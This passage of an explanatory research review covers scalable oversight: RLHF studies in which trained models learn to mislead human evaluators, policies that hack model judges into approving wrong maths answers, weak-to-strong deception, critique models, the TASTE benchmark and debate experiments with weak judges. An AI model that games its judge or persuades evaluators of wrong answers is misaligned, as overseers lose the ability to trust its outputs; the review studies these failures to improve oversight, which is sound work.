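The labels themselves are a different problem, because training may make wrong answers harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task had learned from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest unit tests, to imitate people in a pilot study who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

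The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes per program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
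| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

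The question-answering results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward little except plausibility. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but used the truncated passages, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

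They repeated only the version with general preferences, not the human study. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that task. The human results still show that a model that has learned to persuade can mislead careful people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because these reward models lacked the information an ordinary rater would have.

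### Wang's experiments with model judges

Model judges allow a cleaner test, because researchers can show them the whole problem and check every answer against a key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level maths problems. The reward came from a judge that did not change during training, and Wang asked it only whether each solution's final answer was correct. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

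The table covers the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that the judge, at the start of training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column shows how far the judge's approval of wrong answers had risen from its starting level towards 100%. Wang calls the late-training value of this measure the plateau.

| Judge | AUC | Approval, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Plateau |
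|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |

Approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12. The policies had learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one solution, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 combinations, which could have reassured a developer. Where Wang investigated, the policy was mostly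 giving its most common answers more consistently, and those answers had not detectably improved.

A control run used the correct answers as the reward. It raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused the lack of progress in the runs they scored. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points was too uncertain to count as an improvement, and the short training run may explain why its accuracy never rose. The short run does not explain the falls to 11% and below, since the same policy stayed at 32% in the control run.

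Wang also tested whether a judge holds out longer against hacking the further its capability is ahead of the policy's, and both comparisons went against this idea. The idea fits Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' observation that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang chose the two pairs of judge-policy combinations before running any training with the 3B judge. In the first pair, the 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, yet its plateau measure passed 50% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. In the second pair, the measure passed 50% after 19 steps for the judge with the larger lead and 37 for the other.

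How deeply the policy fooled the judge correlated more clearly with the judge's ability to tell right from wrong, measured by AUC, than with the capability gap. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that a better judge always had a lower plateau. The correlation between the capability gap and the plateau was only −0.30, and its interval includes zero. But 12 combinations that share judges and policies are too few to establish that AUC is the better predictor.

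The experiment was also limited to one type of problem, judges that answered without reasoning first, and two to four runs per combination, and it used no KL penalty. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the gap view remains untested for clearly weaker judges. Still, the results show that plain judging can fail well before the policy overtakes the judge.

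### Learning the right behaviour from flawed labels

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation offers a more hopeful view of plain feedback. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested its central idea, that a strong model may already understand the task well and need only a rough indication of what people want. If most labels are right, the model may find "give the correct answer" easier to learn than "give whatever this judge would approve". It could then outperform the judge, even if the judge had no assistance.

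*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with plenty of data, a strong model that stops training early gives the right answer on every training example, including those with a wrong label. Practical results are more mixed. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), strong students in the field so far can surpass weak teachers but still fall short of models trained on true labels. Labels that are confidently wrong can do severe damage when new data differ from the training data.

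Recent methods therefore try to use weak labels selectively. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides whether it needs the weak label. This helped in every experiment. However, the strong and weak models differed only in size, and future models may also reason and plan differently from their supervisors. The paper also warns of weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well only where its weak supervisor can check.

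The hopeful view is most plausible when the supervisor's mistakes look like noise to the strong model. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a strong model may also be better at learning it. RLHF adds to this risk because the policy keeps generating new answers and earns a reward whenever one exploits the pattern, whereas a fixed set of labels contains only the mistakes already in it. Wang's larger policy could improve with accurate rewards but showed no detectable improvement under any of the flawed judges. But most of those judges were larger than the policy, so this did not directly test weak-to-strong generalisation.

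A fair test of AI assistance should include a strong model trained on the unassisted labels. If that model has already learned to ignore most of the judge's mistakes, correcting those mistakes will improve the labels much more than it improves the model.

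## Why checking a criticism may be easier than finding the flaw

A critic can help a struggling judge only if its comments are easier to check than the answer itself. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows how large the difference can be. Each puzzle is a list of rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to set every variable to true or false so that all the rules hold. With 20 variables, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible settings to search. Checking a proposed solution against 80 rules takes 80 short checks. If a critic claims that the solution breaks rule 37, the judge only has to check that rule.

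This shortcut works only for proving a solution wrong, which takes just one broken rule. A solution is right only if all 80 rules hold, so when the critic finds nothing, the judge must either check them all or trust the critic to have noticed any that fail.

### The argument for recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling extends this reasoning to tasks such as planning and research. Leike and colleagues set it out in 2018, and Leike defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which describes OpenAI's strategy at the time. The argument has four premises: evaluating a result is easier than producing it, helping someone evaluate is easier than doing the original task, people can check the help, and developers can repeat the process on increasingly hard tasks. In an example Leike gave in 2022, one agent proposes a plan, a second names its largest weakness,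 and a person takes that weakness into account when judging the plan.

Leike argues that evaluation is easier than production, using examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. People can also follow a sports match they could never play in and compare phones they could never build. Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. However, if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviews evidently contained some information about quality, but 12 hours of reviewing did not produce a reliable verdict.

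Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Leike points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and that anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog but hardly anyone can tell whether a given file is an encrypted dog. Computer code may also be an exception when the reviewer suspects sabotage and cannot safely run it, because rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that its author has hidden. Leike replies that checking only has to be easier than doing for enough useful work. He adds that if alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers could never convince one another of a solution either. This is a fair point about ordinary research, but training against a judge is close to revising a paper thousands of times until something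 wins the reviewer's approval, which human researchers do not usually do.

The premise is also limited, because it compares how hard two tasks are for someone of a given ability. Leike claims only that assisted people have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems. A chess beginner finds it easier to say who is winning than to win, but may do both badly in games at grandmaster level.

Leike and colleagues used the example of a fantasy novel to support the claim that helping to evaluate work is easier than producing it. One assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar and another could describe how the characters develop. Each job covers one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than the book itself. Naming a plan's largest weakness may not be easier than making the plan, because the critic has to find several weaknesses and compare them, which may take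 as much understanding. Other faults can't be traced to one part of the work, such as the dullness of a novel in which every chapter is competent. Leike answers that a helper can miss flaws as long as people have some other way to find them. That is reasonable for a single review, but in training the policy can learn to produce the kinds of flaw that every helper misses.

The premise that people can check the help is the one closest to the 3-SAT example. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find. Checking that a criticism is true may still leave the judge unsure how much it matters. Suppose a critic objects that a plan to open a factory allows only six weeks for a building permit. The judge can find that assumption in the plan and look up how long permits usually take.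 It is harder to tell whether a delay would ruin the project. A developer could train another helper to answer that question, or reward the critic when people find its comments valid and important. But a proposer trained on people's approval can learn to make wrong answers sound right. A critic trained the same way can learn to make trivial problems sound serious, so the scheme helps only if people are harder to fool about criticisms than about plans.

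Repeating the process can also spread a mistake from an early round to all the later ones, because each new helper learns from people who relied on earlier helpers. Leike concedes that recursive reward modelling will not scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to work until people can supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems could then find better methods. This goal is more modest, but it makes the argument depend heavily on whether alignment research is easy to evaluate. Leike acknowledges that his examples from sport, shopping and peer review do not establish that it is.

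### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Even if people can check criticisms easily, a model must be able to write them. Saunders and colleagues separate three abilities that people often treat as one when they say a model "knows" an answer is wrong. The table uses an example from their data, a story narrated by a character in the video game Minecraft.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Example |
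|---|---|---|
| Generation | Answer the question | "The story is set in a medieval kingdom" |
| Discrimination | Decide whether an answer has a flaw | Yes |
| Critique | State the flaw in words | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |

The generation–discrimination gap is how much better a model is at telling good answers from bad ones than at producing good ones. A model with a large gap can recognise that its own answer is poor, so developers could use its judgments to filter its answers or train it to give better ones. The discrimination–critique gap is how much better a model is at detecting flawed answers than at explaining what is wrong with them. When this second gap is large, the model detects flaws that its criticisms don't mention.

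Discrimination, or telling good answers from bad ones, is a good measure of what a model knows because of how developers train for it. They show the model many answers with the correct verdicts and adjust it until its own verdicts match. Leike argues that this process should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so it would be very hard for a model to hide relevant knowledge. There is no such assurance with critiques, because a model can learn to write plausible comments that leave out the most important flaw.

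A model that can't explain the flaws it detects is a poor assistant. Suppose it reviews 100 answers, 40 of them flawed. It flags 36 of the flawed answers but can explain the flaw in only 24, so it detects 90% of them and explains 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. It also flags six sound answers. The judge can check the 24 explanations and reject those answers with confidence. The other 18 warnings come without a valid reason, and the judge cannot tell which 12 are right and which six are false alarms.

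If the judge ignores these 18 warnings and has no other way to find the flaws, 16 flawed answers get through and the verdicts are 84% accurate. If the judge accepts all the warnings, accuracy rises to 90%, but only because the judge is copying the model, as in RLAIF. Accuracy doesn't measure the full harm to training from ignoring the warnings, because most of the flaws that get through are of one kind, which a policy can learn to make.

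Closing the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them does not guarantee a useful assistant. A model that explains every flaw it detects has no gap, but it helps a judge little if it detects few flaws.

### Critiques of summaries in 2022

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques could help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. Labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news). The researchers trained GPT-3-style language models on human examples of all three abilities, and on people's judgements of whether a critique was valid and helpful. They used the same model as proposer and critic, so the critic should in principle have been able to recognise any mistake that the proposer could.

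Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with the model's critiques. The summaries came from models and from people, some of whom had written misleading summaries on purpose. With critiques, the labellers found about 50% more flaws, and they found the intended flaw in the misleading summaries 50% more often.

The model's critiques partly replaced the assisted labellers' own checking. These labellers used about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labellers found flaws. If the total rose by half, the assisted labellers must have found only about half as many flaws on their own as the unassisted labellers did. They may have looked less hard, or the critiques may have covered flaws they would have found anyway.

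Leike called the result surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He suggested two explanations: the labellers may not have been very careful, or models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws. Either explanation would limit what the experiment shows about harder tasks, where careful people fail because they don't understand the answer. The experiment also counted flaws and did not train a model on the resulting judgements. A labeller who finds three flaws instead of two may still prefer the same summary, leaving the preference data unchanged. OpenAI later applied the approach to code with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs.

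Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different sizes. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their answers were harder to criticise. When each model criticised its own summaries, the larger models still did better, so their gains in critique skill made up for the added difficulty. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and 3-SAT, where a program could check every critique.

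Larger models could also use their own critiques to improve a summary. Writing a critique first worked better than revising directly when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept a good one. The smallest models did not improve with either method. The larger models' improvement is evidence that their critiques had real content, because a merely persuasive comment would not help a model write a better summary.

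The results for the discrimination–critique gap were less encouraging. The researchers found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small and reported that his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of a large one, even with programs built for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size.

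### Can models judge AI safety proposals?

Flaws in a summary are fairly easy to check against the text. Research proposals are closer to the work that recursive reward modelling would eventually have to supervise, but nobody can look up which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal in total. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate human performance,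 the team checked these preferences against scores from the two researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion, and those scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's advantage over chance is slim. With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

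The comparison with people is imperfect, partly because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. The 77% is also an estimate from separate scores. Where another researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, agreement was 83%. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. TASTE therefore tests whether a model could stand in for an experienced researcher's opinion, which is narrower than testing whether it can recognise good research.

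Fable 5 did worse on the pairs that most resemble RLHF. Preference training normally compares two answers to the same prompt, but 74 of the 92 pairs in TASTE contain proposals written for different questions. Fable 5 scored 69% on those 74 and 60% overall, so it must have agreed with the experts on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Baig and colleagues trace much of the problem to models favouring whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Removing the question improved the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are very few, but the pattern looks more like a shared bias than random error. Swapping the order of the proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

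General ability seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can judge open-ended proposals as experts do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored close to chance on TASTE. Tests of related skills may not be much better guides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, leads *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models design experiments, but cautions that the score may partly reflect leaked test material and that the benchmark may have more to do with experimental design than with research taste.

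Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing research whose results they can measure. Anthropic built automated researchers that search for ways to correct a known fault in a model, train the model for about half an hour and keep what improves its score on safety benchmarks. No person has to judge the ideas, because the scores are used to determine whether a fix works. Where such a benchmark exists and measures the right thing, there is little need for a critic. The judge most needs a critic when the results can't be measured, which is also where models have so far shown the least ability to tell good work from bad.

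A model that scores low on TASTE may still be useful as an assistant. The benchmark tests only the choice between two proposals, so it measures discrimination and not critique. A model that chooses badly could still correctly point out that a proposal repeats an earlier study. It would be less suited to the role in Leike's example, because naming the largest weakness requires the same weighing of merits as choosing between proposals. An expert should not defer to the model either, since that would lower the expert's agreement with colleagues from about 77% to 60%. By the break-even condition, a helper that is right 60% of the time can still improve an expert's verdicts, but only if the expert resists most of its mistakes. For every point of accuracy the expert loses on the pairs the model gets wrong, the expert must gain at least two-thirds of a point on the pairs the model gets right.

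The researchers' disagreements suggest which criticisms would be useful. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one person not knowing about relevant earlier work. A critic could settle many of these by pointing to a sentence or a paper, much as it would point to a broken rule in a 3-SAT puzzle. But it has nothing to point to that would settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

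Talking to a colleague did not reliably resolve such differences either. After discussion, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. If ten minutes with a proposal and an expert colleague leaves researchers no closer to agreement overall, an AI critic working under the same conditions is unlikely to do much more than correct misreadings and supply missing references.

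## How much better than the judge the critic must be

A critic can change a verdict by correcting misreadings and supplying missing references, provided it notices things the judge would have missed. How often that happens depends on the critic advantage, which is how much more accurately the critic classifies answers as right or wrong than the judge does unaided. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared this advantage with the benefit of debate in five pairs of models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post they rewrote in June. They did not train any model on the resulting verdicts, so their results concern only the quality of labels.

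### The experiment

In each trial, the stronger model of the pair first wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The two copies then wrote two rounds of speeches, neither seeing the other's speech for a round while writing its own. The weaker model, acting as judge, then read everything and decided whether the solution was correct. The models were given prompts for these roles but no special training.

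The same judges also gave verdicts after open consultancy, in answer-only judging, and after a debate that stopped after the critic's opening message.

The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems that hidden tests could mark automatically. The logic tasks were 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right new grid. The maths tasks were more than 700 olympiad problems, marked only on the final answer. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* warned against marking this way because models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps. A critic that rejects such a solution for its bad reasoning is marked wrong, so the maths results deserve less weight than the others.

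### Two baselines and two headlines

On code and logic, debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The lower end of the published range, 7 points, comes from a rerun of one pair with a simpler prompt. With maths included, Elasky and colleagues report gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The maths experiments reused three of the original pairs.

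The post's table of scores lets us compare debate with answer-only judging, which is the comparison relevant to plain RLHF. The last two columns below give debate's gain in points.

| Task | Critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
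| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.8 | +15.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
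| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

Compared with answer-only judging, debate improved scores in four of the eight pairings, three of them by a lot. It made almost no difference to gpt-oss on either task, and it lowered the weakest judge's maths score.

The two baselines give similar results on code and logic but not on maths, because consultancy made all three judges worse at maths. The gpt-oss judge's score fell by 6.8 points when it read the proposer's defence of its answer, and rose by 6.4 when a critic was added. Debate therefore beat consultancy, but the judge would have scored about the same with neither transcript.

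The baseline mattered in earlier work too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat a judge who answered directly when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but otherwise the results were mixed.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results with smaller models. Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the proposed answers usually did at least as well as those who read a transcript. In one coding format, where two models each proposed a program, the judge approved wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate and 30% of the time without one. The May paper attributes this increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark, which can lead a judge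 to the wrong verdict even when the argument is sound. The February judges were also small, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, did not benefit from debate in the later experiments either.

### What the successful pairs had in common

Elasky and colleagues infer that for criticism to help, the critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it.

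A programming problem about trees illustrates both conditions. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement, found no errors and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge checked it for itself using three nodes and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

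In another problem, the program was wrong only when n was 0, and the critic identified that case. But the gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks in which a special rule made the program handle 0 correctly. The code had no such rule, and the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

The table below covers the five original pairs. The critic's macro-F1 can be recomputed from the published error rates, and the critic advantage is that score minus the judge's answer-only score. "Own checking" is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some of its own verification.

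| Judge and task | Judge solves alone | Critic's model: checking minus solving | Critic advantage | Own checking, consultancy → debate | Debate's gain over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 12.5% | 28 points | +18 | 88% → 91% | +18.7 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 28.8% | 18 points | +12 | 100% → 100% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65.2% | 16 points | +19 | 99% → 98% | +17.2 |
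| gpt-oss-20B, code | 59.0% | 12 points | −6 | 82% → 31% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 52.0% | 11 points | +1 | 67% → 53% | +1.0 |

The judge's raw ability did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles but gained the most, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems and gained nothing. A judge can evidently check an objection to an answer without being able to produce the answer itself. Ability may still matter within a task, since the only judge that benefited on code was also the best programmer of the three. The June post describes a capability threshold that varies by task. Judges below it summarise instead of verifying.

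Elasky and colleagues also reject the generation–discrimination gap as a predictor, since it was positive in all five pairs. The gap's size may still matter, because the three successful pairs had the three largest gaps. Five pairs are too few to choose between a rule based on this gap and one based on critic advantage.

The evidence for the checking condition is weaker. Claude Opus classified the judges' reasoning, and nobody had yet compared its classifications with a human's. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling noise, but the smaller differences in that column may be noise. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot separate one condition from the other.

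The gpt-oss critic was about six points worse than its judge as a classifier, a larger gap than the paper's "slightly negative" suggests. The judge still scored about the same with the critic as without it, so it was not simply copying the critic's verdicts, even though it did less checking of its own.

### How large the margin must be

The original pairs do not show where the benefit begins, because none of them had a critic advantage between 1 and 12 points. Reruns on the code problems fill in part of this range. Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions and criticisms from Qwen3.5-122B but varied the judge between the original 35B model and the 122B model itself. They also tried a simpler prompt without the instructions to distrust the proposer. The critic's macro-F1 was about 0.856 throughout.

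| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Critic advantage | With critic's opening message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 19.5 points | 0.846 | 18.5 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 11.0 points | 0.847 | 10.1 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 6.8 points | 0.846 | 5.7 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 5.5 points | 0.847 | 4.6 points |

There is no sign of a minimum margin here. Each judge's score rose to just below the critic's. For judges that check what they read, the critic advantage is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the benefit. With a five-point advantage, the developer has to decide whether a gain of about five points justifies the expense.

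This pattern is partly built into the calculation. The critic advantage and the gain both subtract the same answer-only score, so a lower answer-only score raises both. The more informative result is that the score with criticism hardly changed while the answer-only score rose by 14 points.

The reruns also show that a poor baseline can exaggerate the value of a critic. Simplifying the prompt took almost no effort and raised the 35B judge's score by 8.5 points, nearly half of the critic's apparent contribution. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's answer-only score by 6.9 points, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. Developers should therefore look for the prompt that works best for each judge on its own before adding a critic.

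In the last two rows, the same model acted as proposer, critic and judge, and the critic still helped. So a separate search for errors can help even when the judge could have done the same search itself.

Knowing that the critic is generally stronger than the judge is a poor substitute for measuring how much better it is. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed all the model judges on standard benchmarks. Its debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but they coincided with a drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been due to chance. Elasky and colleagues recommend a small trial on problems with known answers to test whether the critic classifies better than the judge and to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

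### Which mistakes the critic removes

Nearly all of debate's benefit over consultancy came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, an error that does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones. The pattern is different when debate is compared with answer-only judging. The figures below are errors per 100 solutions.

| Judge | Error | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
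| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Wrong answers approved | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| | Right answers rejected | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | Wrong answers approved | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| | Right answers rejected | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | Wrong answers approved | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| | Right answers rejected | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

On code, debate halved the number of wrong answers the judges approved, regardless of the baseline. On logic, the unaided judges often rejected correct grids because they had worked out the wrong rule. An explanation from the proposer fixed most of those errors but also led the judges to accept more wrong grids. Adding the critic reversed some or all of that increase.

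Overall, Opus 4.5 approved slightly more wrong answers with help than without it, so a developer who mainly fears rewarding wrong answers would see no improvement. Its verdicts were still much more informative, because it had stopped rejecting a third of the correct answers.

The wrong answers that survive criticism may also be the harmful kind. In at least 89% of the judges' wrong approvals on the logic puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it. Critics that approved wrong answers usually made the same mistake. If a policy learned to propose rules that fool both the judge and the critic, more criticism from the same critic would not remove the reward for doing so.

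Critics also invented faults. They objected to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of cases on logic, but in 3% to 11% of cases on code. In the code cases reviewed, most false objections rested on a mistaken trace of what the program would do. A model that cannot run the program may find such a trace convincing, whereas the example grids make an invented rule easier to expose.

### Whether the judge is only deferring

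The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right about a program and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and Qwen3-4B's from 0.775 to 0.522. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" its verdicts.

These figures alone don't prove that. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, and all three judges were well short of that. The problems the critic got wrong are also likely to be harder, so the judge would have done worse on them anyway. We would also need to know how well each judge did on those same problems before it read the criticism.

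In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of their critics'. Replacing the 35B judge with a much better one also barely changed the score after a debate. These results therefore show no clear complementarity between judge and critic, and the critics' verdicts alone would have made labels of about the same quality.

The high rates of checking do not contradict this. A judge can check every objection and still reach the critic's verdict nearly every time if the critic is usually right and its mistakes are hard to spot. The reason to keep the judge is to protect against a critic that tries to mislead it. These experiments did not test that protection, because the critics were told to give an honest assessment.

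### Whether the metric favours debate

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, but one that approves 90% at random has a macro-F1 of only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so debate could score higher than consultancy even if it didn't help judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

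Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, which approved 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, while the real difference was 14. They also recalculated the gains using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected. It carries the same information as Youden's index:

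balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, however often it approves. Unlike macro-F1, balanced accuracy also does not change with the share of answers that are right. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two judges looking for rule violations that occur in 8.3% of responses. The first catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, but the second has the higher macro-F1, 0.71 to 0.68.

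The same five of eight pairings still gain significantly over consultancy in balanced accuracy, so the objection does not overturn the result, but it does affect the size of the gains. The larger Qwen pair on maths gains 15.5 points in macro-F1, but 6.3 points in balanced accuracy and only 2.5 in ordinary accuracy. The gains of the three successful pairs on code and logic hold up much better, at 13 to 14 points of balanced accuracy. Compared with answer-only judging, those three pairs gain about 14 to 17 points and the other two gain nothing, based on the published error rates.

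### Critics from another family

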